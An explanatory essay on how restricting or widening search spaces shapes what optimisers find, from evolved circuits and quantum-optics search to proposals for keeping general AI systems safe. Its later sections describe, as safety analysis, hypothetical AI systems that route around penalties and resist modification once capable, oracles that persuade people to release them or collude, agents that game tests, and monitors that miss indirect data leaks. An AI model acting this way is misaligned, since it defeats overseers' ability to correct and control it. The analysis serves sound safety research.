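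What an agent sees can also determine which exploits are available to it. Dharna and colleagues describe an earlier agent that learned *Pokémon Red* by reinforcement learning and earned a reward whenever the screen looked new. It stopped exploring near the start of the game and stood watching the animated water and flowers, which kept producing new images. An agent that received only a text map could not have used this exploit, because the map would not change when a flower moved. The developer kept the pixel input but raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent resumed exploring.

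Running several models in one harness, and one model in several harnesses, would show how much the model and the harness each contribute. A simple scripted player with the same tools would be a useful baseline, as random search was in neural architecture search. If a script with a route planner gets nearly as far as the language model, most of the progress is due to the route planner.

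## What do designers lose when they narrow the search?

Designers usually learn what they lose by restricting a search only when someone omits a limit that most of them would have imposed, and the search finds something that limit would have excluded. The best-known case is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in 1996.

### A circuit without a clock

Engineers normally design digital circuits under strict rules. Signals count only as 0 or 1, and a clock makes the parts change in step, so each has time to settle before the next uses its output. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) explains that people need these rules because they cannot work out the physics of every component at once. Evolutionary search needs only a measurement of how well a finished circuit performs, so Thompson dropped the rules.

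The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a grid of 64 by 64 cells that a computer can rewire at any time. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could exchange signals with its four neighbours and compute a simple logical function. The genotype was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell. No string could damage the chip, so Thompson could allow all of them.

The circuit received a square wave of either 1,000 or 10,000 cycles per second and had to output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a signal would take under 500 nanoseconds to go through all 100 cells once, while one cycle of the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible. It would have been impossible in idealised logic, which ignores delays, because the two tones are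 the same alternation of highs and lows at different speeds.

A program loaded each of 50 genotypes onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the resulting circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 2,550, the best circuit produced waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". From about generation 4,100, it switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. The run took two to three weeks.

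To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze the outputs of as many as possible without harming the circuit's performance. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some had no connected path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

The chip's temperature had varied by about 10°C during evolution, and the circuit worked across that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker.

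In the 1997 paper, Thompson moved the circuit to another region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. This was a milder test than moving the circuit to a different chip. Thompson did worry that the circuit would work on only one chip, and people who retell the story often state this as fact.

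Thompson did not repeat the run under clocked logic, but we can work out what a clock would have changed. At 100,000 ticks a second, the high half of each cycle lasts 50 ticks for the low tone and 5 for the high tone, so a four-bit counter can tell them apart. Each cell has 10,000 nanoseconds to settle between ticks, so it makes no difference if heat slows a cell from 5 nanoseconds to 6, or if an unconnected neighbour briefly disturbs it. The circuit should therefore work on any chip of the same type, but a search confined to clocked logic could not have discovered that the task can be done without a clock.

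Thompson hoped to keep the search free and still get reliable circuits by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would put the reliability requirement in the evaluator instead of the encoding. Thompson was not certain it would work, since no set of tests can include every combination of conditions.

### The evolved radio

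*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output repeats at a steady rate, with a target of 25,000 cycles per second. Layzell supplied ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them, but no capacitors, which normally provide the timing. Random transistor circuits almost never oscillate, and runs that rewarded only oscillation had failed, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise.

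Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but amplified radio signals from nearby computers, with the circuit board's metal tracks acting as an aerial. These circuits scored well because the signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds that the evaluator measured.

The radio was an exploit to anyone who wanted an oscillator, but Bird and Layzell were more interested in it as a discovery, because evolution had built a sensor that nobody had specified. They argue that a simulation could hardly have produced it, since a programmer has to decide in advance which outside signals exist and how they affect the circuit.

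The real oscillators had problems too. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached. Bird and Layzell accept that constraining evolution would make the circuits easier to understand, but say it would also give up any advantages of unconventional design.

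### Ten dimensions instead of nine

*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) introduced Melvin, a program that searches entirely in simulation, so it could not pick up stray signals or depend on the room temperature. Melvin assembles virtual experiments from standard optics laboratory parts, such as beam splitters and holograms, and calculates the quantum state of the light that comes out. When a group of parts proves useful, Melvin adds the group to its toolbox as a single unit.

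A restricted toolbox still allows a vast number of experiments. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020), in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, give an example with 120 choices for each of 15 elements, or about 10³¹ arrangements.

Krenn was looking for new forms of entanglement, in which measurements on separate photons give linked results. If the linked property were colour, a photon pair with three-dimensional entanglement would always turn out to be both red, both green or both blue. Melvin had two crystals, each able to produce one such pair. Two pairs give 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so Krenn assumed that nine dimensions was the maximum. After about 50,000 processor-hours, Melvin had found states with 21 different entanglement structures. Twenty had nine dimensions or fewer, and one had ten.

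In the ten-dimensional experiment, either the first crystal produces all the photons or the second one does, rather than each producing one pair. The paths line up so that the photons seem to have passed through both crystals. The two possibilities are in superposition, so the photons' source becomes another property that can be entangled. Zou, Wang and Mandel had pioneered the underlying technique in 1991, but Krenn didn't know about it and had not put it in the toolbox.

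Melvin could find this experiment because Krenn had restricted the parts but not their combinations. A rule that each crystal must produce one pair would have seemed to simply describe the equipment, but it would have excluded the result. The objective was also broad enough to accept many kinds of entanglement. A search for one particular nine-dimensional state would have discarded the ten-dimensional one.

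Krenn's team then applied the idea to other experiments by hand. According to Dharna and colleagues, who interviewed Krenn, studying Melvin's results also led the team to describe optical experiments as graphs, in which points stand for photon paths and lines for sources of photon pairs.

Researchers have since used the graphs to find a limit that applies to every arrangement of these parts. In a GHZ state, all the photons share the same value of some property, and the number of possible values is the state's dimension. Krenn, Firsching and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States* that, with four or more photons, sources of photon pairs cannot produce a GHZ state whose dimension equals or exceeds the number of photons. They also list a stronger result from September 2026, Rishi Rajasekaran's proof that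 the dimension cannot exceed 2 with six or more photons. Extensive numerical searches had already failed to find a higher dimension.

Adding one new part, a three-photon source, removes the limit. Li and Liu (2026), in *Unbounded GHZ dimension from fixed-order multiphoton sources*, proved that such sources can produce GHZ states of any dimension, given enough paths. The case of six paths, which other researchers had worked out earlier, shows why. Six paths can be split into two sets of three in ten ways, and a source that feeds one set can only combine with the source that feeds the other. If the two sources in each split share a value that no other split uses, the result is a ten-dimensional GHZ state. With pair sources, it takes three to fill six paths, and sources with different values can combine to fill them, which produces unwanted mixtures.

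### The humanoid that slid on its hips

The missing restrictions in the circuit and photon searches concerned how parts combine. Designers also restrict behaviour. In simulations of walking robots, they usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and makes learning easier, because a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the ground would otherwise get less credit for its good steps.

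*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that looks for many ways of moving instead of a single best one. It sorts a humanoid's gaits by the share of time each foot touches the ground and tries to find a fast gait for every combination. One of its jumping gaits had the left foot on the ground 30% of the time and the right foot 22%.

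The team had assumed that a robot could not move with both feet off the ground nearly all the time. They later told Dharna and colleagues that when they removed the height cutoff, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

The policy network could already have produced this sliding gait, but with the cutoff in place, the trial would have ended as the robot fell, before sliding could earn any reward. The cutoff therefore worked like a severe penalty. Losing the gait matters little if the goal is a robot that walks, but more if the goal is to learn all the ways a body can move, perhaps so that a robot with damaged feet can keep going.

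### Which kind of limit costs most?

In these four cases, designers would have lost the most by limiting how parts could be combined. Thompson's circuit and Krenn's ten-dimensional state both used ordinary parts in arrangements that experts had good reason not to try. A designer who leaves out a part knows what is missing and can put it back, but a rule about arrangements excludes solutions that nobody has listed, and the designer may not recognise it as a rule. Krenn, for example, thought of the limit of nine dimensions as a fact about two crystals.

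A limit on parts rules out a design completely when nothing else can do the missing part's job, as with pair sources and GHZ states, but often something else can. Layzell's oscillators worked without capacitors, and the tokamak controller held its plasma steady after the team removed the coils that strained the machine.

A cutoff on behaviour is the easiest limit to test because the designer can remove it for one run and see what changes. Apart from the radio, the hip-slide was the least useful of the four results for its original purpose.

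However, limits on combinations also provide the most protection. Thompson's and Layzell's circuits were sensitive to heat, nearby equipment and small differences between components, which are problems that conventional design rules prevent. Krenn's search avoided such problems without restricting the arrangements, because the simulator gave each part only its known behaviour. This is a good compromise where an accurate simulator exists, but it would have excluded Thompson's circuit, which depended on behaviour that the chip's designers had not intended. Limits on combinations also don't always lose good solutions. FunSearch found larger sets once the researchers restricted it to symmetric ones, though they already had evidence for that restriction.

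### The failures that nobody reports

These cases are famous because they are surprising. If a researcher loosens a restriction and gets nothing useful, there is usually no paper. Collections of anecdotes, such as the one by Dharna and colleagues, therefore cannot show how often loosening a restriction helps. Thompson describes one successful run in detail and mentions only briefly that earlier attempts with a cruder score had failed. The search had also got stuck on circuits that connected the input straight to the output before the score was recalibrated.

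One verified example is enough to prove that restrictions can exclude valuable solutions, so the objection does not undermine that claim. But a designer deciding whether to loosen a restriction needs to know how often loosening helps, and few studies count both the cases where it does and the cases where it doesn't.

Two of the searches give partial counts. Half of Layzell's 20 runs produced a working oscillator, although Bird and Layzell do not say how many of the others produced radios. One of Melvin's 21 entanglement structures exceeded the expected limit, but the 21 exclude arrangements that produced nothing of interest. Neither search had a restricted version for comparison.

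Long and Rinard's program-repair experiments and the tests of AlphaStar's speed cap are better evidence because they compared narrow and wide search spaces directly. In both, the widest space contained everything in the narrower ones, but the search did worse there than with a moderate limit.

A low success rate matters less when the results are easy to sort. Melvin's failures used up processor time, and the program could recognise a ten-dimensional state by calculation. For Krenn, one surprise was well worth 50,000 processor-hours, or nearly six years on a single core. A wrong patch that passes the tests causes more trouble, because a developer has to find the fault by reading the code, or may miss the fault and put the patch into use.

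## How do practitioners decide how much to allow?

Practitioners can rarely calculate how wide a search space should be, so they mostly adjust it by trial and error. They may start with a small space and let it grow, or start with a large one and remove the parts that cause problems. They may also sample a space before searching it, or have a program learn the encoding from good solutions.

### Growing from a small start

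Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced NEAT, the algorithm behind several of the CPPN experiments, in 2002. It evolves a neural network's structure along with its weights:

1. Every network starts with its inputs connected directly to its outputs and no hidden nodes in between.
2. Most mutations adjust weights, but a few add a connection or a node.
3. The program groups similar networks into species and divides each network's score by the size of its species. A new structure therefore has time to improve before it must compete with the whole population.

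*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* calls this gradual addition of parts to networks that already work "complexification". In Whigham's terms it is a search bias, because the encoding can express large networks from the start but the search reaches them only through smaller ones.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested each part of NEAT by removing it. The task was to move a cart so that two poles hinged to it stayed balanced for 30 simulated minutes.

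| Version | Networks tried before success | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random starting structures, with 1 to 10 hidden nodes | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random starting structures, no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| Fixed structure, with 10 hidden nodes | 30,239 | 80% |

The averages leave out failed runs, which makes the last three versions look better than they were, and those versions had only 20 runs each. Even so, starting with random structures made the search more than six times as long.

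The last row does not show that a fixed size is bad in itself. ESP, another method with 10 hidden nodes in a fixed arrangement, needed about 3,800 networks, not significantly more than NEAT. In a harder version, where the network could not sense how fast the cart and poles were moving, ESP needed 169,466 networks and NEAT needed 33,184. ESP got stuck and restarted with a new random number of hidden nodes about four times per solution. Without the restarts, the two methods worked at similar rates. Growth helped here mainly because nobody had to guess the right size.

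Starting with the simplest networks does not protect against simple exploits. In the harder version, a network could keep the poles up by jerking the cart back and forth, without computing the poles' speeds. This exploit is simpler than the intended solution, so the search may well find it first. Earlier researchers had added a penalty for oscillation to the objective, and Stanley and Miikkulainen kept it.

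### Closing loopholes as they appear

Other designers start with a wide search space and inspect the top scorers. If one of them is an exploit, they change the evaluator, simulator or encoding to rule it out, then run the search again. Lehman and colleagues describe this as routine in their field, where "bugs are fixed, experiments are refocused" and the surprising result often goes unpublished.

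Georgiev and colleagues had to decide how much to allow when AlphaEvolve exploited weak verifiers and, in some cases, unreliable answers from cheap language models. They recommend designing the verifier carefully, based on their experience rather than a controlled comparison.

This method excludes only what someone has seen go wrong, so it rules out few good solutions. But it is hard to know when to stop. If one run in ten ends in a particular exploit, there is a 12% chance that 20 runs will all miss it, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. A repair can also lead to a new exploit, as when Krčah's second jumping score produced creatures that fell on their heads. And because each loophole is closed only after it causes a failure, the method is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real tokamak.

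### Sampling a space in advance

A designer can also draw random candidates before the search to see what the space mostly contains. The RegNet researchers compared whole spaces of neural networks this way. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) uses the same method for robot movement. Its search space came from a model trained on recordings of a simulated robot moving. The model turns a list of 50 numbers into a way of moving.

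They drew 10,000 random lists, ran each one, and measured how varied and how good the behaviour was. For comparison, they drew 10,000 random settings of an ordinary neural network controller with about 20,000 weights. The trained model gave more varied and better behaviour in all four environments. In the two hardest, a maze and a robot arm task, the random controllers scored almost nothing. An untrained copy of the model did much worse than the trained one, so the good behaviour came from the training, not the model's design. The sample took a twentieth as many trials as one of their full searches.

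Random sampling finds what is common in a search space, so it will probably miss a rare exploit. A search looks for rare extremes, and its objective may lead it straight to that exploit. A sample can therefore show that a space is mostly useless, but not that it is safe.

Good results on a sample do not guarantee a good search either. In *On the Automatic Design of a Representation for Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, Medvet and Bartoli evolved the mapping from bit strings to programs. They scored each mapping on 100 sample strings, by how rarely different strings gave the same program and, in some versions, by its locality. On the test problems, the evolved mappings were much less redundant and had better locality than the mapping used in standard grammatical evolution. In actual searches, however, human-designed mappings usually beat the average evolved one, and the best evolved mapping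 beat all of them on only one of three problems. They quote Kenneth De Jong, who called adapting the representation "perhaps the most difficult and least understood area" of designing evolutionary algorithms.

### Grammars that change during a run

A search program can adjust its encoding as it runs. Whigham's system changed its grammar during the run to favour the rules that had produced the fittest program, and this improved results on the 6-multiplexer. Giving each rule its own score improved results further.

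Mégane, Lourenço and Machado (2021), in *Probabilistic Grammatical Evolution*, attach a probability to every option in the grammar. Suppose `e` can become either `e o e` or `v`, each with probability 0.5. The genotype is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.2 selects the first option and 0.7 the second. After each generation, the program updates the grammar:

1. It takes the best program, alternating between the best of the current generation and the best so far.
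2. It counts how often that program used each option. Each option that it used gains 0.01 times its share of the uses of that symbol.
3. Each option that it did not use loses 1% of its probability.
4. The program adjusts the probabilities for each symbol equally so that they add up to 1.

If the best program used the first option once and the second twice, the probabilities become 0.5033 and 0.5067. They add up to 1.01, so the program subtracts 0.005 from each, leaving about 0.498 and 0.502.

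These steps are small, but they accumulate. By the same formula, if the best programs never used one of the two options, its probability would fall from 50% to about 17% over the 50 generations of a run. After about 80 generations it would be below 1%, and from then on it would roughly halve every generation. The search bias would in practice have become a language bias, although nobody had decided to remove the option.

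Over 100 runs, grammatical evolution with learned probabilities had significantly lower errors than the standard version on a formula-fitting problem and on predicting house prices. It did no better overall than structured grammatical evolution, which keeps a separate list of choices for each grammar symbol and does not learn probabilities. On new house-price data, the average errors were 0.84 with learned probabilities, 0.90 for the standard method and 0.79 for the structured one. *Co-evolutionary Probabilistic Structured Grammatical Evolution* (2022) reports that one earlier attempt performed about as well as standard grammatical evolution and another beat it on two of four problems.

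### Encodings learned from past solutions

In *Discovering Representations for Black-box Optimization*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2020) learned a whole encoding during a search. They used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each solution into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the solution from them. A search can then vary those numbers, and the network builds the full solution. The danger is that the network can build only the kinds of solution it was trained on. Gaier and colleagues write that a model trained on white faces "will never generate a black face".

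The test problem was a robot arm with 20, 200 or 1,000 joints, which had to reach 1,950 different regions while keeping its joint angles similar. The program stored the best solution for each region and kept retraining the autoencoder on the stored solutions. One version created every new solution by averaging an old one with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. This version explored too little and, with 20 joints, ended up worse than an ordinary search. The full method also used ordinary mutations, and it adjusted the balance between the two methods according to which had recently produced improvements. With 1,000 joints, it found good solutions far faster than searches that used only mutation.

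A search using the finished encoding could also find the full range of solutions again in about 10,000 trials. When another optimiser used the encoding to reach new targets, the arm still kept its joint angles similar, although the new objective did not reward this. The encoding had carried this requirement over from the old task, which was convenient here but could be an unwanted, unstated restriction on a different task.

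In *Expressivity of Parameterized and Data-driven Representations in Quality Diversity Search* (2021), Hagg, Berns and colleagues measured how much variety a search loses when it uses a learned encoding. They searched for varied, symmetrical shapes, each defined by 16 numbers. One search varied those numbers directly, and the other varied the code of an autoencoder trained on 512 random shapes. Over ten repetitions, the direct search found a significantly more varied set of shapes, while the learned encoding gave more symmetrical ones. Retraining the autoencoder on good shapes from the direct search narrowed the gap in variety but did not close it. Hagg and colleagues recommend using the learned code to judge how similar two shapes are, and searching the original parameters whenever they are available.

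Bendib and colleagues got the opposite result on the robot arm task, where searching their 50-number space scored 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.02 for the same search over a controller's weights. The results probably differ because almost any setting of the 16 shape numbers produces a usable shape, whereas most settings of 20,000 weights produce no useful movement. A learned encoding is therefore most attractive when most settings of the direct encoding don't work.

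Experiments by Bendib and colleagues also show how much the training data matters. In the maze, results got steadily worse as recordings of expert behaviour replaced recordings of random exploration, because the experts followed only a few routes. A model trained on data from one of the researchers' own earlier searches scored 5,654 on a walking task, compared with 16,471 for a model trained on exploration data. In the maze, the difference in results between these two data sources was within the variation between runs. The researchers acknowledge that their model stays fixed during a search, which puts a "hard ceiling" on new behaviour, and they leave updating it mid-search to future work.

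Other recent systems adapt as they go. AgentNAS builds a new search space for each task. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, each new program tries to improve the best object found so far. Georgiev and colleagues report that early programs tend to explore broadly and later ones to make fine adjustments, so the search bias changes without anyone setting a schedule.

The researchers using AlphaEvolve also influenced its search without excluding any programs. On one problem about sets of points, it found only mediocre answers until they told it that a set of a certain smaller size existed. It then found sets of that size. In their experience, showing it earlier solutions only for small cases led to programs that worked more generally.

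### What the decision depends on

Whether to widen a search space depends on the strength of the evaluator, the cost of checking results by hand, the harm an exploit would do if someone used it, and the value of an unexpected answer. As a rough rule, widening is worthwhile if

gV > emH + C.

Here g is the chance that the wider space yields a better solution, V is the value of that solution, e is the chance that an exploit wins, m is the chance that the checks miss it, H is the harm it would then do, and C is the extra effort of searching and checking.

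The table applies the rule to two invented cases, an insulin pump controller and an early study of shapes for a building. The values are in arbitrary units.

| | Insulin pump | Building shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a better solution (g) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value of a better solution (V) | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that an exploit wins (e) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the checks miss it (m) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
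| Harm if someone uses it (H) | 10,000 | 1 |
| Extra cost (C) | 1 | 1 |
| Expected benefit | 2 | 2 |
| Expected cost | 51 | 1.03 |

The pump's designer should keep the space narrow, even though exploits are less likely there than in the building study. To justify the wider space, the checks would have to miss fewer than one exploit in 1,000, compared with one in 20 for the building study. Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but the harm differs so much between the two cases that rough guesses are enough. The designer could still run a wide search in simulation to see what the narrow space leaves out, then add only features that people understand and have tested.

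In mathematics, a correct checker can reduce m almost to zero, which favours a wide search space. *EPOCH* (2026) describes a system with explicit rules for the evidence a candidate needs before the search may keep it as a discovery. Specialists in each subject still have to supply the tests.

Checking results can become harder even when the search does not change. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, other AI systems could prove the size of a set and, in one case, convert the proof into a form that a computer could check. In four and five dimensions, the proofs were too hard to convert, so the researchers checked them by hand.

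In the building study, almost any surprising shape is harmless, because a person looks at every shape before anyone builds it and can reject a useless one in a few seconds. Hagg and colleagues note that architects and engineers often run an optimiser at the start of a project to survey the possibilities, and that a system's "ability to surprise" can be valuable in such work. This designer should search the original parameters, because a learned encoding would mostly return shapes like those it was trained on. However, even this search space can be too wide. Program-repair tools found fewer correct patches in their largest search spaces, and a shape study could likewise use all its evaluations on useless shapes.

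## Can narrowing the solution space keep general-purpose AI systems safe?

A general-purpose AI system combines the hard parts of the insulin pump and the building study. People want it because it can take on tasks that nobody has listed, but some of its mistakes could do as much harm as a faulty pump. The argument for keeping such a system safe by restricting it has four premises:

1. People can describe the harmful outcomes in advance.
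2. The interface between the system and the world can exclude those outcomes.
3. The exclusion still holds when the system searches hard for a high score.
4. The restricted system is useful enough that people will accept the restriction.

If all four conditions hold, the system is safe even when its objective is wrong. A chess program that can output only legal moves meets all four, but the conditions become harder to defend as the range of tasks grows.

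### Describing harm in advance

Some harms are easy to specify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to write, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. A designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

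Designers may also leave out a harm that seems too obvious to mention, as happened with the tokamak's coils.

One way around the problem is to list what the system may do instead of what it must not do. An appointment system that can only book, move and cancel appointments needs no general definition of harm. However, permitted actions can still have unacceptable outcomes, since the system could cancel every appointment in the hospital.

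### Actions that are safe only separately

Suppose an office agent takes 30 steps and at each one picks from a menu of 20 actions. Someone has checked each action and found it harmless. Some sequences will still be harmful. For example, the agent's job includes reading the payroll file and emailing customers, but if it reads the file and then emails it to a customer, it leaks payroll data. Checking every sequence is impractical because there are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, and a program that checked a million per second would need more than 10²⁵ years.

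The menu also limits the agent very little if one action is open-ended. A message of 100 letters and spaces can take about 10¹⁴³ forms, far more than the number of 30-step sequences. If an action runs code that the agent has written, the other 19 hardly matter, because the code can do anything the computer's permissions allow. Some evolved programs, for example, tampered with their own evaluators. Free text acts less directly, but a person who follows emailed instructions can carry out actions that the menu left out.

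Instead of checking the sequences one by one, a designer can use a monitor that records whether the agent has read private data and, if so, blocks all outgoing messages. The monitor needs only one bit of memory and covers every sequence. If one of the 20 actions reads private data and one sends messages, about 55% of the sequences remain available. However, the rule also prevents the agent from sending the payroll to the company's accountant. It also misses indirect leaks, such as a summary that the agent saves in a shared folder and another program later sends out.

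Limiting an agent to a few actions does not make a bad reward safe, because the theorems on policy sets still apply if the agent can choose among those actions at random.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

A ban may exclude one harmful plan but leave a very similar one available. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the former online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates this with an imaginary AI system whose goal is human happiness. As the system becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a large penalty for that, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise all known drugs, and it starts to design a new one. After further penalties, it considers building a separate machine to administer the drugs, paying people to do it, and running an advertising campaign for heroin. It then behaves well until it is too capable for the programmers to modify, when it finds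 a way to make human brains produce their own opiates.

The penalties fail because they don't change the reason the first plan scored well. If the objective ranks heroin highly, it will probably rank heroin's close substitutes highly too. Arbital lists three preconditions for this to keep happening. The system must search for whatever best meets a criterion, the domain must be too complicated for anyone to list all the relevant alternatives, and the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because a designer who bans the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them works just like the centre.

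A comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes Douglas Lenat's account of Eurisko, a program he used to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some ships as fuel tenders, and Eurisko used warships that could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to make swapping slower. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged so it would not slow the fleet.

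Similarly, in the program-repair experiments, banning known bad edits mostly led the tools to other wrong patches. But removing the coils from the tokamak controller worked, because the machine had a fixed set of coils and the controller could not find a new one that did the same damage. The argument against relying on a narrower search space is strong for language, software and chemistry, where close substitutes are plentiful, and much weaker for a machine with a few known controls.

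One reply is that the system should learn the purpose of a ban. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When its programmers forbid breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and so on. The robot could instead treat these bans as examples and infer that it should not break vases at all. A commenter adds that neural networks often generalise well to new cases. Another answers that this helps only if the intended rule is simpler than the unintended one. If people give rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits the data.

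Today's language models would understand the vase rule without a long list of colours. But a model can understand a rule and still break it, as agents did when they exploited the tests in *ImpossibleBench*.

In a different reply to Arbital, a commenter named Paul agrees that an explicit goal with a series of penalties attached is hopeless, but doubts that sensible people will build such a system. The author answers that other advanced designs will probably also end up searching a rich space for a maximum. Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning fall in between. Nobody writes a complete goal into them, but their training favours whatever scored well. The argument applies to them to the extent that they have learned to look for high-scoring substitutes.

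Arbital recommends restricting the system to approved kinds of strategy. This avoids an endless series of bans, but it may exclude the unfamiliar solutions people wanted from the system. Go players learn to play a move called a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line of the board. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played one on the fifth line against Lee Sedol, and David Silver recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that it helped win the game. Experts writing a list of approved moves would have left it out. AlphaGo didn't need such a list because a bad move could only lose a game, whereas an unfamiliar medical treatment can kill someone.

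### Six ways to restrict a system

The main proposals restrict different things, and each needs someone to supply a specification.

| Proposal | What the designer restricts | What someone must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted oracle | The answers it can give | A list of safe answers and a way to score them |
| Bounded services | Information, computing power and time for each task | The task and its limits |
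| Run-time shield | The actions available at each step | Unsafe states and which actions can lead to them |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Which systems may operate, based on a proof or a bound on risk | Acceptable effects and a model of the world |
| Scientist AI | Outputs, and the signals used in training | How to separate facts from claims, plus harms and a risk threshold |
| Permissions by design | Tools and the movement of data | Which data may go where |

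### Oracles with a short list of answers

An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, but it can still influence the world through the people who read its answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle rewarded for accuracy may choose a wording that makes its prediction come true.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers the worst case, in which an oracle has unlimited intelligence and would gain the highest possible reward by persuading someone to release it. In the paper's low-bandwidth design, the oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe, such as the names of companies whose shares might rise. Its reward must depend only on the current answer, because otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

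The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose people trust any 5-bit message, and they ask two oracles for half each of a 10-bit answer. Each half is one of 32 trusted messages, but the halves can combine into 1,024 answers that nobody has checked. If people can only score the two halves together, both oracles have an incentive to cooperate on a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can divide into parts and check one part at a time.

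Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows longer answers. Occasionally a random event hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares the answer with what happened to determine the reward. The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. In a toy experiment, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the predictions. When people saw them, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8, because the prediction attracted investors and customers. The network still predicted 6, because it had learned to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

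This experiment tests the incentive only in a very simple setting and does not test the low-bandwidth design. The loss of usefulness is easier to see. A choice from 1,000 answers conveys about 10 bits, which is enough to pick a promising drug from a list but not to describe a new one. The counterfactual oracle can describe a new drug, but people can reward it properly only if they are willing to test the drug without reading the oracle's answer.

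### Bounded services

Eric Drexler proposed replacing a single general agent with many specialised services. *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task using bounded resources in bounded time. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that developers can control a service by limiting its inputs, memory and computing power, even if they don't understand its internal workings. A system cannot use information it never received and cannot infer. If developers also penalise its use of resources, stronger optimisation should remove abilities it doesn't need, much as designing a faster racing car removes the space for passengers.

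Since 2019, however, developers have mostly trained large models on broad data and adapted each one to many tasks. A translation service built on such a model may also be able to write software. Drexler partly anticipates this objection, arguing that a system can have broad knowledge and still perform a bounded task. But developers must then limit the system's tools, time and memory, because they can no longer rely on it lacking the relevant knowledge.

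Drexler argues from engineering practice rather than from an experiment comparing services with agents. He expects little loss of usefulness, because an automated development system could build a new service whenever someone needed one. This may be true of most work, but some customers will want an agent that pursues an open-ended goal, such as making money, with very little supervision. Drexler accepts that people could use the services to build such agents, and that there is "no bright line" between services and agents.

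### Shields and guarantees

A run-time shield checks each action just before an agent takes it and blocks any that could lead to an unsafe state. Suppose a tank has a capacity of 100 litres, its tap adds up to 2 litres per second, and the tap must stay open for at least 3 seconds once it has opened. To prevent overflow, a shield must stop the agent from opening the tap when the tank contains more than 94 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the tap can close. Below that level, the agent can follow any policy, so the shield restricts it very little.

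Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields of this kind for reinforcement learning in 2017 and tested them on small simulated tasks. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the shield's model. If the tap actually delivers 3 litres per second, opening it at 94 litres can bring the total to 103.

Guaranteed safe AI extends this approach to whole systems. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't. For a self-driving car, they also suggest monitors that check whether road conditions still match the model and switch to a simpler backup system if they don't.

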